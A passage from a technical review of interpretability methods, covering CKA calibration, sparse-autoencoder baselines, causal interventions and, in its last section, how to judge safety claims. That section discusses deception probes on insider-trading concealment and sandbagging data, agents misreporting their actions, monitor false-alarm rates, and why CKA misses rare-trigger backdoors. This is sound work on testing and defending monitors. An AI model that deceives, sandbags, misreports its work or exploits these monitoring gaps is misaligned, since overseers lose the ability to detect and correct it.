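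The other explanation is the calibration itself. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level at every layer, so calibration can't reverse the order of two models whose scores clearly differ. For CKA, the layers with the highest effective dimensionality set the threshold, even when the best real score comes from other layers. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 and its threshold is 0.10, while a large model's best score is 0.45 and its threshold is 0.25. The calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27, so the large model looks less aligned. If the chance level at the large model's best pair of layers were only 0.10, calibrating that pair alone would give 0.39.

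Shi and colleagues found that the thresholds followed the highest chance level in four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between CKA and model size.

| Family | Highest raw CKA | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia because the raw scores rose almost four times as fast as the threshold. When the researchers compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. The trend may therefore disappear because the method combines a search over layers with a threshold that depends on dimensionality, so global convergence remains an open question. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum does not reliably fix this. The researchers expected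 it to preserve the trend in LLaMA-1, but the correlation became −0.88.

Even at a fixed layer, the trend with model size can depend on how the activations are preprocessed. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before scaling each activation to length 1. When Shi and colleagues scaled the activations without limiting extreme values, the trends at the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant.

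Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of images rose from 256 to 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, so the median rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. When Shi and colleagues kept the ratio of neighbours to inputs the same, 10 and 100 neighbours gave medians within 4% of each other. Researchers should match this ratio before comparing scores from different numbers of inputs.

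### Untrained networks

An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of a score comes from the data and the architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used this baseline to test how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each model:

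- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output

For each SAE, a language model read examples that activated a latent and wrote an explanation of it. It then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in other examples activated the latent. In Pythia-6.9B, these judgements were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained one. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were often similar too. The gap in interpretability was larger in the smallest models.

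In another baseline, the trained model was run with each occurrence of a token replaced by a new random vector. Explanations of the resulting latents did little better than chance. The interpretability score can therefore be low, but a high score doesn't require the network to have learned anything.

Random transformers can still have latents that are easy to explain. One possible cause, according to Heap and colleagues, is that language is sparse, meaning that any given word or topic is usually absent. If an input vector is $x=Dz$, where $z$ has only a few nonzero entries, then a random matrix $W$ turns it into $Wx=(WD)z$, so the same few entries are active along new directions. An SAE can then find a latent for a particular word, and "responds to this word" is a good explanation of that latent. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLPs may make activations sparser.

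A different measure, how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as it should if latents come to represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average interpretability score is not evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

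*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compared SAEs from a trained Pythia-1B with SAEs from an untrained version, using measures that rely on labelled concepts. One measure, sparse probing, finds the latent that best separates examples with and without a concept, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. Another takes a classifier that has confused profession with gender and tests whether ablating a few gender-related latents makes it better at identifying professions. SAEs from the trained model did much better on both tests, but their automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher.

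Part of this gap comes from the networks, not the SAEs. Ordinary probes on the residual stream were 94% accurate in the trained model and 84% in the untrained one, so the untrained model had less for an SAE to find. The untrained model did better on a third supervised test, which checks whether ablating the latents for one class leaves the probes for other classes intact. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because the test measures changes in accuracy, which was already lower in the untrained model.

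### Randomizing the autoencoder

Supervised measures can also give high scores to an SAE that has learned little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained but fixed parts of the SAE at random values. In Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary SAE and one with random decoder directions both scored 0.70 on sparse probing, while one with random encoder directions scored 0.65. Guessing would give 0.50.

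The SAEs had 73,728 latents, and sparse probing uses the best one for each concept. This is the selection problem again, because with so many latents to choose from, some random ones will fit well.

SAEs with random decoders did worse than ordinary SAEs on other tests. One explained 58% of the variance, against 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same type. When the researchers used latents to change one fact about a city or person without changing others, random decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62 and ordinary SAEs 0.72 to 0.74. A third baseline matched ordinary SAEs on this test and nearly matched them on interpretability, but it was only partly random. Its decoder directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with the starting directions stayed at 0.8 or more, so up to 36% of each direction's squared length could be perpendicular to its starting direction.

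### Data with a known answer

Researchers can't check an SAE's latents against the true features of a language model, because nobody knows what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, at least for data of this kind. The synthetic features were active independently of each other, which is unlikely in a real model.

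Sometimes researchers know only which direction a score should move. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applied the SAEBench tests to SAEs at many points during training. Some scores got worse with more training, which makes them a doubtful way to rank finished SAEs.

Synthetic data can also show whether a surprising result comes from the method. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines MolmoBot, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. One linear probe read distances to the target of up to 15 cm, and another read longer distances. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.04, which suggested that the model has separate codes for near and far. Deleting 32 directions that carried far distances reduced the far probe's $R^2$ from 0.84 to almost zero, but the near probe still worked well,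 with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

But training two probes on different ranges might produce different directions even if the model had only one code. To check, the researchers created synthetic activations that encode distance along a single direction and trained the same probes on them. The cosine similarity between the probes' directions was 0.95, so splitting the range doesn't explain the low value for MolmoBot.

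Comparing 0.04 with 0.95 still exaggerates the contrast. Two versions of the same MolmoBot probe, trained on separate halves of the data, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.23. The synthetic activations must have been much less noisy than the real ones, so 0.23 is the fairer value to compare with 0.04. The control also covers only a single straight direction. If the model encoded distance along one curve that bends at about 15 cm, the near and far probes would also find different directions.

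### Which baseline answers which objection

Answering some objections requires baselines from earlier sections. Split halves measure how reproducible a direction is, and control tasks measure how much a probe could memorize.

| Objection | Baseline | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated activations would score as high | Shuffle the pairing of inputs, or use a measure with a known chance value | Does not rule out similarity that comes from the inputs; grouped data need a restricted shuffle |
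| The researchers reported the best of many scores | Retake the same maximum in every shuffle | With raw CKA, high-dimensional layers set the threshold and can reverse a trend; misses choices that nobody recorded |
| The structure does not come from training | Run the same analysis on untrained networks | The result can depend on how the weights are randomized; some scores are not comparable between networks with different abilities |
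| Any large dictionary of latents would do as well | Fix parts of the SAE at random values | Partly fixed directions can still learn; a random decoder leaves the encoder free to learn |
| The method would miss the effect, or create it | Use synthetic data with a known answer | Covers only the alternatives that someone builds; the noise must match that of real activations |

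## Confirming a conclusion by intervention

Baselines can show that a score is higher than chance, selection or an untrained network would produce, but it takes an intervention to show that the network uses what the score measures. Interventions also need their own controls.

### A procedure

1. Predict the change in output before intervening, including its size if possible. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, test whether Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable that records whether to carry a one. If it does, copying that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, which has one, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Any other change counts against the hypothesis. The share of cases in which the output matches the prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).
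2. Use values that the network produces on real inputs. Copying an activation from another run is usually safer than setting it to zero or to an arbitrary large number.
3. Compare the effect with that of random directions, matched for the size of the change. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds about 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. Ablating a direction that holds 10% therefore removes about 410 times as much, and could do more damage for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues checked this for the text–image direction in Chameleon-7B. Across a block of early layers, ablating it lowered accuracy on the spatial task by 15.2 points more than on the control task. For random directions that removed equally much, the difference was −1.9 points on average.
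4. Vary the strength. A partial ablation changes $h$ to $h-\alpha(v^\top h)v$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. An effect that appears only at one extreme setting may be general damage. Researchers who choose $\alpha$ by looking at the results should test it on other examples, as Zhang and colleagues did by choosing it on 125 and testing on another 125.
5. Check that the outputs are still valid answers and that unrelated abilities survive. Accuracy also falls when a model produces nonsense or gives the same answer every time.

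### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

These terms describe different claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: changing this representation is enough to change the output | Copy it from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not | The network may normally use another route |
| Necessity: the behaviour depends on this representation | Ablate it, or replace it with its value from a run without the behaviour | The change may have damaged something else |
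| Specificity: the effect concerns this property | Measure other behaviours, and intervene on matched random directions | The controls cover only what someone thought to test |

If patching a set of components changes the network's behaviour, that shows only that the set is sufficient on the inputs tested. Another set might also be sufficient, and the network might produce the behaviour without this one. Joshi and colleagues warn that researchers often call the set "the mechanism" on this evidence alone.

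### A patch that opens a new route

Even a sufficiency test can mislead, because a patch can create the route it seems to reveal. Suppose that a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a property is present and −1 when it is absent. The later layers read only the second, which is 0 on every natural input, so the network can't be using the property at this layer. Now patch along the diagonal $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, from a run with activation $s=(1,0)$ into a run with activation $b=(-1,0)$:

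$$b+(v^\top s-v^\top b)\,v=(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1).$$

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes. The two runs differed only in the first coordinate, but the patch wrote half of that difference into each coordinate. Neither patching one coordinate alone nor copying the whole activation changes the output.

For a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the first coordinate, the second coordinate becomes $2\sin\theta\cos\theta=\sin2\theta$, which is largest at 45 degrees. A method like DAS, which searches for the direction with the strongest effect, would therefore return the diagonal.

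*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and reports it in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 output whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

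Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched the activations along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

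| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: the DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same direction, without the part that the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all hidden units | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: the DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same direction, without the part that the name-choosing heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
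| Residual stream: the whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on its output. About half of the DAS direction's squared length lies in these dimensions, as with the diagonal in the example. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned.

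The residual stream direction passed the same tests. The researchers separately computed the direction that most strongly shifts the name-choosing heads' attention, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such patches work as described but reject the label "illusion". They argue that activations vary across inputs in many directions, including some that the next matrix ignores, so a genuine representation will usually include a part that the matrix ignores.

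Wu and colleagues support this with a small example network from Makelov and colleagues. For an input $x$, its hidden activation is $(x,0,x)$ and its output is $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. Patching along $h_3$ has the same effect as patching along the diagonal $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, but Makelov and colleagues treat $h_3$ as the true carrier of the signal and the diagonal as illusory. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing the part of the $h_3$ direction that the output ignores leaves only 20% of the direction's effect, so the genuine direction fails the test.

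That figure comes from leaving the remaining vector shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect, although they write that this would strengthen their objection. Their broader point still holds, because rescaling also restores the full effect for the illusory direction. What remains of both is a multiple of $(0,2,1)$, the only direction that affects the output, so the test can't tell them apart in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where copying all the hidden units doesn't produce the effect either.

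Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch flips only 4.2% of answers and so mostly fails. A percentage fall in preference can exaggerate an effect, since moving the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a fall of about 50%. But GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 before the patch, so a fall of 46.7% brings the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a real shift even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components contribute to this signal, and that three effects of this size would change the answer.

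The objection is stronger for another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts that GPT-2 XL recalls, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so each direction may do no more than produce one particular answer.

Despite their dispute, the two groups agree on a good deal. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about name position. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two real signals that cancel out, though they think this unlikely. A direction needs further evidence if intervening on it works but copying the whole component does not. The same mismatch appeared at the first number's position in the number-comparison mechanism.

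### Joining two unrelated directions

A direction can mislead even if the network uses it for something. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained an intervention on Pythia-1B in which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "are" should follow "the woman". English has no such rule, but the intervention had a strong effect. It joined a direction along which the model represents gender to another direction that affects the verb. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

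They used a slightly more flexible kind of map than ordinary DAS. Swapping one coordinate under an invertible linear map changes the activation $b$ to

$$b+m^\top(s-b)\,n,\qquad m^\top n=1,$$

where $m$ is the direction that the intervention reads and $n$ is the direction that it writes. A rotation forces $m$ and $n$ to be equal, but a general linear map doesn't. In the two-coordinate example, $m=(1,0)$ and $n=(1,k)$ turn $(-1,0)$ into $(1,2k)$, so the second coordinate can change by any amount. The map that Sutter, Yao and colleagues used applies a rotation, then a linear map to just two coordinates.

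In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but this map found one that seemed to work. The researchers then moved activations around the map's two-dimensional plane. Position along one diagonal showed whether a sum had a carry, but moving along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by 10. For subject-verb agreement in number, which is a real rule, the two directions were not perpendicular. The researchers could also make the carry change the answer by numbers other than 10, which no method of addition requires.

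Ablating the plane lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after ablating random planes. The plane was therefore almost unnecessary for correct answers, even though intervening on it was enough to change them. The researchers also prove that rotations can produce parasite features, under stricter conditions. A useful control is to run the same search for a rule that the network certainly doesn't follow. If that search also succeeds, success for the proposed rule is little evidence that the network follows it.

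### Backup pathways

Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive, because language models can compensate for an ablation. Makelov and colleagues make the same point, citing *The Hydra Effect*, which found that later components can start contributing when an earlier one is missing. GPT-2 has such backups for the heads that choose the name.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's score, and a later component acts as a backup, adding nothing while the head works but 2 when it is missing. Ablating the head alone lowers the score by only 1, and ablating the backup alone has no effect, so both look unimportant. Ablating the two together lowers the score by 3. Ablating the head while holding later components at their original values also lowers the score by 3, which is the head's own contribution. Ordinary ablation of the head gives the net loss of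 1, which is the relevant number for someone who wants to remove a behaviour.

Information can also be spread over several components that are active at once, so testing them one at a time can miss it. Wu and colleagues found that no single attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 0% for name position. The two most important heads together gave less than 20%, while the attention module's whole output gave about 48%.

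Similar harm from ablating two sites may not mean that they hold duplicate copies of the same information. In the image-and-language model Emu3, Zhang and colleagues found that ablating the first eight layers and ablating the last eight did similar harm to each task, with a correlation of 0.97 across tasks. They suggest that the model holds redundant copies of spatial information. But if either copy were enough, ablating one should do little harm. The correlation would also appear if the late layers depended on what the early layers wrote. Ablating both sets of layers together would help distinguish these explanations, because if there are separate copies, the combined harm should be much greater than the harm from either ablation alone.

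### Activations outside their natural range

In the two-coordinate example, the patch produced $(0,1)$, which never occurs naturally. We may learn nothing about ordinary runs from how the later layers respond to such an activation. Copying values from real runs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. For example, if natural activations lie on the unit circle, taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is off the circle even though each coordinate has a natural value.

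*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far activations diverge from natural ones under three common interventions: patching along the difference between two averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and DAS. It used the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural activations was larger than the distance between two natural samples, even when accuracy was high.

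As Sutter, Yao and colleagues explain, a departure from natural activations is harmless if it is confined to directions that the network ignores, but it can produce a false result if it switches on an unusual pathway. Researchers should compare altered and natural activations at the patched layer and at later ones. An intervention that passes this check can still mislead, because a parasite feature can move an activation to a value that the network normally produces for other inputs.

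### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS looks for a variable after rotating the activations. Since networks might store variables in curved or tangled ways, it seems sensible to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on these maps, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it, under these conditions:

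- The possible inputs are countable, as text prompts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be assigned to the layers in order.

Roughly, an unrestricted map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Because every activation identifies its input, the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable for that input and store it in a chosen coordinate. After the researcher swaps that coordinate, the inverse map can compute the algorithm's new output and choose an activation that makes the network produce it.

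On the task of completing sentences with the right name, flexible maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in Pythia models with random weights. Pythia-410M began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Rotations reached nearly perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA followed the model's own accuracy much more closely.

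Flexible maps can also erase differences between layers. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects for equality, rotations worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier layers, which suggested where the network handles each equality. With flexible maps, every layer matched almost equally well.

Restricting the maps to rotations and a small number of coordinates makes the test informative again, because it can then fail. But the restriction is an assumption about how networks store variables. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks do so. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Parasite features show that even linear maps can be too permissive.

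Testing the maps on new kinds of data is another safeguard. The flexible maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names. An untrained network is also a good control, because if a map succeeds there, the algorithm came from the map.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A claim about location also requires that each variable have a separate part of the network and that interventions on that part have the right effects.

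### Sorting claims by the evidence they need

Joshi and colleagues base a procedure for checking claims on Pearl's ladder. They recommend that researchers first state the exact quantity that would answer their question, then ask whether the evidence determines that quantity or fits several explanations equally well, and whether they can collect the missing evidence. The table applies this procedure to some common claims.

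| Claim | Usual evidence | What the evidence establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model computes with this property | A probe predicts it | The property is decodable | An intervention on its representation |
| These components are the mechanism | Patching them changes behaviour | They are sufficient on the inputs tested | Tests of necessity and of other routes |
| The model has a variable for honesty | A steering vector changes behaviour | The vector gives some control | Transfer to new inputs, and little effect on other concepts |
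| These latents are the model's own features | An SAE reconstructs activations well | They are one sparse description that fits | Reasons to rule out other descriptions that fit as well |

The evidence needed also depends on the intended use. Identifying a group of directions that together represent a concept may be enough for steering, but editing one piece of knowledge requires distinguishing the directions within the group.

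In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They judged the strength of a claim partly from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. The result is therefore better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

They place necessity for a particular input on the top rung of the ladder, because it concerns what would have happened in that case. Such questions are easier to answer for neural networks than in medicine, since a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed. In the backup example, the loss from ablating the head is 1 if the backup can respond and 3 if it can't.

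### When a statistic and an intervention agree or disagree

Agreement is strong evidence only if the intervention would probably have failed on a direction the network doesn't use. By Bayes' rule, a successful intervention multiplies the odds that the network uses the direction by

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{used})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{not used})}.$$

If 80% of the directions a network uses and 5% of those it doesn't use would pass an intervention test, a pass raises the odds that a direction is used by a factor of 16. If a flexible search lets 70% of unused directions pass, the factor is only 1.1. Tests on untrained networks, false rules and random directions help to estimate the pass rate for unused directions. A pass is also stronger evidence when the direction comes from a method that didn't use the intervention's results, such as a probe fitted only to labels.

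When a probe is accurate but changing the activations along its direction has no effect, the probe may have found the wrong direction, as the least-squares probes did. Another possibility is that a backup compensated for the change, so anyone arguing that the network doesn't use the property should also try joint ablations.

In the opposite case, an intervention changes the output even though the statistic is unremarkable. The network may use the direction despite its weak signal, as with the hard features in earlier examples, or the intervention may have activated a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. If the network does use the direction, ablating it in ordinary runs should change the output, unless a backup compensates. An unused pathway is the more likely explanation if the effect appears only when the patch pushes activations outside their natural range, or if it disappears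 when the researcher copies the whole component.

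## Judging a safety claim that rests on activation statistics

The evidence needed for a safety claim depends on how people will use the claim. A company that uses a probe to raise alarms needs to know how often the alarms are right. A company that relies on a model having lost a dangerous ability needs to know that nobody can easily restore it.

### "This probe detects deception"

A detector doesn't need causal evidence, but it has to work in situations unlike those in its training data without raising too many false alarms.

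In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations in role-playing scenarios, then tested it on three other datasets. Two involve concealing insider trading, and the third involves deliberately underperforming on tests (sandbagging). They measured the probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on the sandbagging dataset.

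The activations contained the information that the probe missed. Probes trained directly on each new dataset reached between 0.869 and 0.950, using only the 100 largest principal components of the role-playing activations. Yoo and Skapars then used labels from the new datasets to find sets of about 8 to 15 components that transfer. On these components, a probe trained only on role-playing reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging. Choosing the same number of components by variance worked much worse on those two datasets. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

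An auditor looking for a new kind of deception won't have labelled examples of it. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the role-playing examples at each end of every component and choose the components whose contrast seemed likely to generalize. A probe on the 19 chosen components reached 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset but only 0.662 on sandbagging. These results cover one model and one training dataset.

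The instructions researchers give a model when collecting a probe's training data can affect the probe's performance more than the choice of layer. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT. Each probe learned to tell whether the model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive, using its activations on the same factual sentences under both kinds of instruction. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the choice of factual sentences 2.5%. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the wording explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers on Gemma.

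With the standard wording, which tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten datasets. At 0.374 the probe was worse than guessing, because honest answers tended to get higher deception scores than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It answered a question about known software problems truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when a model doesn't lie in a role that calls for lying. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

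Instructions aimed at a specific type of deception, such as concealment, worked better. For every dataset, at least one probe built with such instructions beat the standard one, and the best for each dataset averaged 0.797, against 0.689 for the standard probe. But the researchers picked these probes after seeing the results, which inflates the average just as reporting the best of many layer pairs does. In a fairer test, they chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset and checked it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. A single probe chosen in advance for all ten datasets averaged only 0.721. Specialized probes can therefore help a company that knows what kind of deception to expect, but they protect less against kinds nobody anticipated.

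### From AUROC to alarms

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor in use has to pick one. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang and colleagues who studied navigation puzzles) shows how much the choice matters. The researchers gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures that might lead an agent to misreport what it had done. A language model compared the agents' reports with the record of their actions and labelled the misleading ones. The researchers then fed transcripts from Gemini agents to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on GLM's activations. Such a probe can be a useful detector, but it gives no information about Gemini's own activations.

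The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. The table shows what it caught at three thresholds.

| False alarms per turn without deception | Share of 37 runs with false claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The middle figure means 21 runs out of 37, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 71%.

The study counts false alarms per turn, but runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, and a person would have to investigate every run that contains an alarm. If false alarms occur independently on each turn, the share of honest runs with at least one is

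$$1-(1-0.02)^{16}=0.276.$$

If instead they all fall in the same few runs, the share is about 2%.

The AUROC narrows this range, assuming that it compares whole runs and that the false-alarm rate comes from similar honest runs. An AUROC of 0.979 means an honest run outscores a deceptive one in only 2.1% of pairs. At the 2% threshold, 43.2% of deceptive runs score too low to raise an alarm, so every honest run that raises an alarm outscores all of those deceptive runs. If a share $b$ of honest runs raise an alarm, these cases make up $0.432\,b$ of all pairs. That share can't exceed 0.021, so $b$ is at most 4.86%.

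Now suppose that a company monitors 10,000 runs, of which 1% contain false claims. The probe catches about 57 of those 100 runs.

| Honest runs with a false alarm | Number of false alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (all in the same few runs) | 198 | 22% |
| 4.86% (the most that the AUROC allows) | 481 | 11% |
| 27.6% (independent turns) | 2,734 | 2% |

Even in the best case, most alarms are false and the probe misses 43 deceptive runs, so shutting down agents automatically on this evidence would be a mistake. The probe could still save reviewers a lot of work. At a false-alarm rate of 4.86%, they would read about 540 runs to find the 57 deceptive ones it catches, compared with about 5,700 if they picked runs at random.

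These figures depend heavily on how common deception is. If 10% of runs contained false claims, 56% of alarms would be correct at the same rate of false alarms. In the benchmark, the overall rate of deception ranged from 0% to 24.8% across nine models, on tasks that Zhang and colleagues designed to create pressure. A company therefore needs to estimate how common deception is in its own use of the model before it can interpret an alarm.

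### "Fine-tuning left the model unchanged"

Developers sometimes support this claim with a high CKA score between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. To see what such a score can miss, suppose that fine-tuning leaves the activations exactly as they were on most inputs, but on a random fraction $f$ replaces them with unrelated activations from the same distribution. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred activations for $n$ inputs before and after, with variance 1 in each of $p$ dimensions. With many inputs, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ are both close to $nI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Only the unchanged inputs contribute to $Y^\top X$, which is therefore close to $(1-f)\,nI$. This gives

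$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{(1-f)^2n^2p}{n\sqrt p\cdot n\sqrt p}=(1-f)^2.$$

If the activations change completely on 1% of inputs, CKA falls only to 0.98. The result is the same when the variances are unequal, because the covariance matrix cancels.

If the test set contains none of the affected inputs, CKA stays at exactly 1. A test set is likely to miss the inputs affected by a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a rare trigger. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, about 90% of random test sets with 1,000 inputs won't include it.

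In an earlier example, moving one activation out of a thousand far enough brought CKA close to zero, but here a complete change on 1% of inputs barely changes the statistic.

After fine-tuning, a more sensitive comparison is available. The fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so the two normally share the same coordinates. A reviewer can therefore compute the relative change for each input,

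$$d_i=\frac{\|h'_i-h_i\|}{\|h_i\|},$$

where $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the activations before and after. In the example, $d_i$ is 0 for 99% of inputs and about $\sqrt2$ for the rest, because unrelated vectors of equal length are roughly at right angles. Sorting the inputs by $d_i$ shows the reviewer where to look for changes in behaviour. This only works for inputs in the test set, and a developer who has also rewritten the weights into different coordinates would make every $d_i$ large.

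The reviewer also needs to know what CKA score an acceptable amount of fine-tuning produces. Fine-tuning several copies of the original model on harmless text for the same length of time gives a reasonable range of scores. Whatever the score, the reviewer still has to compare the models' outputs.

### "The model has forgotten this"

Developers use unlearning, further training to remove knowledge or behaviour, to make dangerous information harder to obtain. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) took three models that accept both text and images, trained them to refuse harmful requests in one format, and tested them in the other.

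After LLaVA-1.5 was trained to unlearn its responses to harmful text, the success rate of harmful requests made through images of text fell from 86% to 1%. Yet CKA between the model's activations for harmful images before and after unlearning was 0.95. Anyone judging by CKA would have concluded that training on text hardly affected how the model responds to images. In the other five combinations of model and training format, a lower CKA in the untrained format went with a larger effect on behaviour in that format. CKA was therefore usually informative in this study, but six cases are too few to establish how reliable it is.

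Balaji and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that LLaVA's behaviour changed because unlearning moved a shared decision boundary near the output without changing the activations much. Another possibility is that the activations did change and CKA missed it. The researchers computed CKA separately for each kind of input, such as 100 harmful images or 100 safe ones. Suppose unlearning adds the same vector to the activation for every harmful image, and later layers respond to this vector by refusing. CKA subtracts the group's mean, which removes the added vector completely, so the score is exactly 1 even though every answer has changed.

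Combining harmful and safe images before computing CKA would reveal such a shift. For example, suppose that the two groups have the same distribution before unlearning, with variance 1 in each of 25 dimensions, and that unlearning moves the harmful half by 6 along one dimension. The variance along that dimension rises from 1 to $1+6^2/4=10$, and

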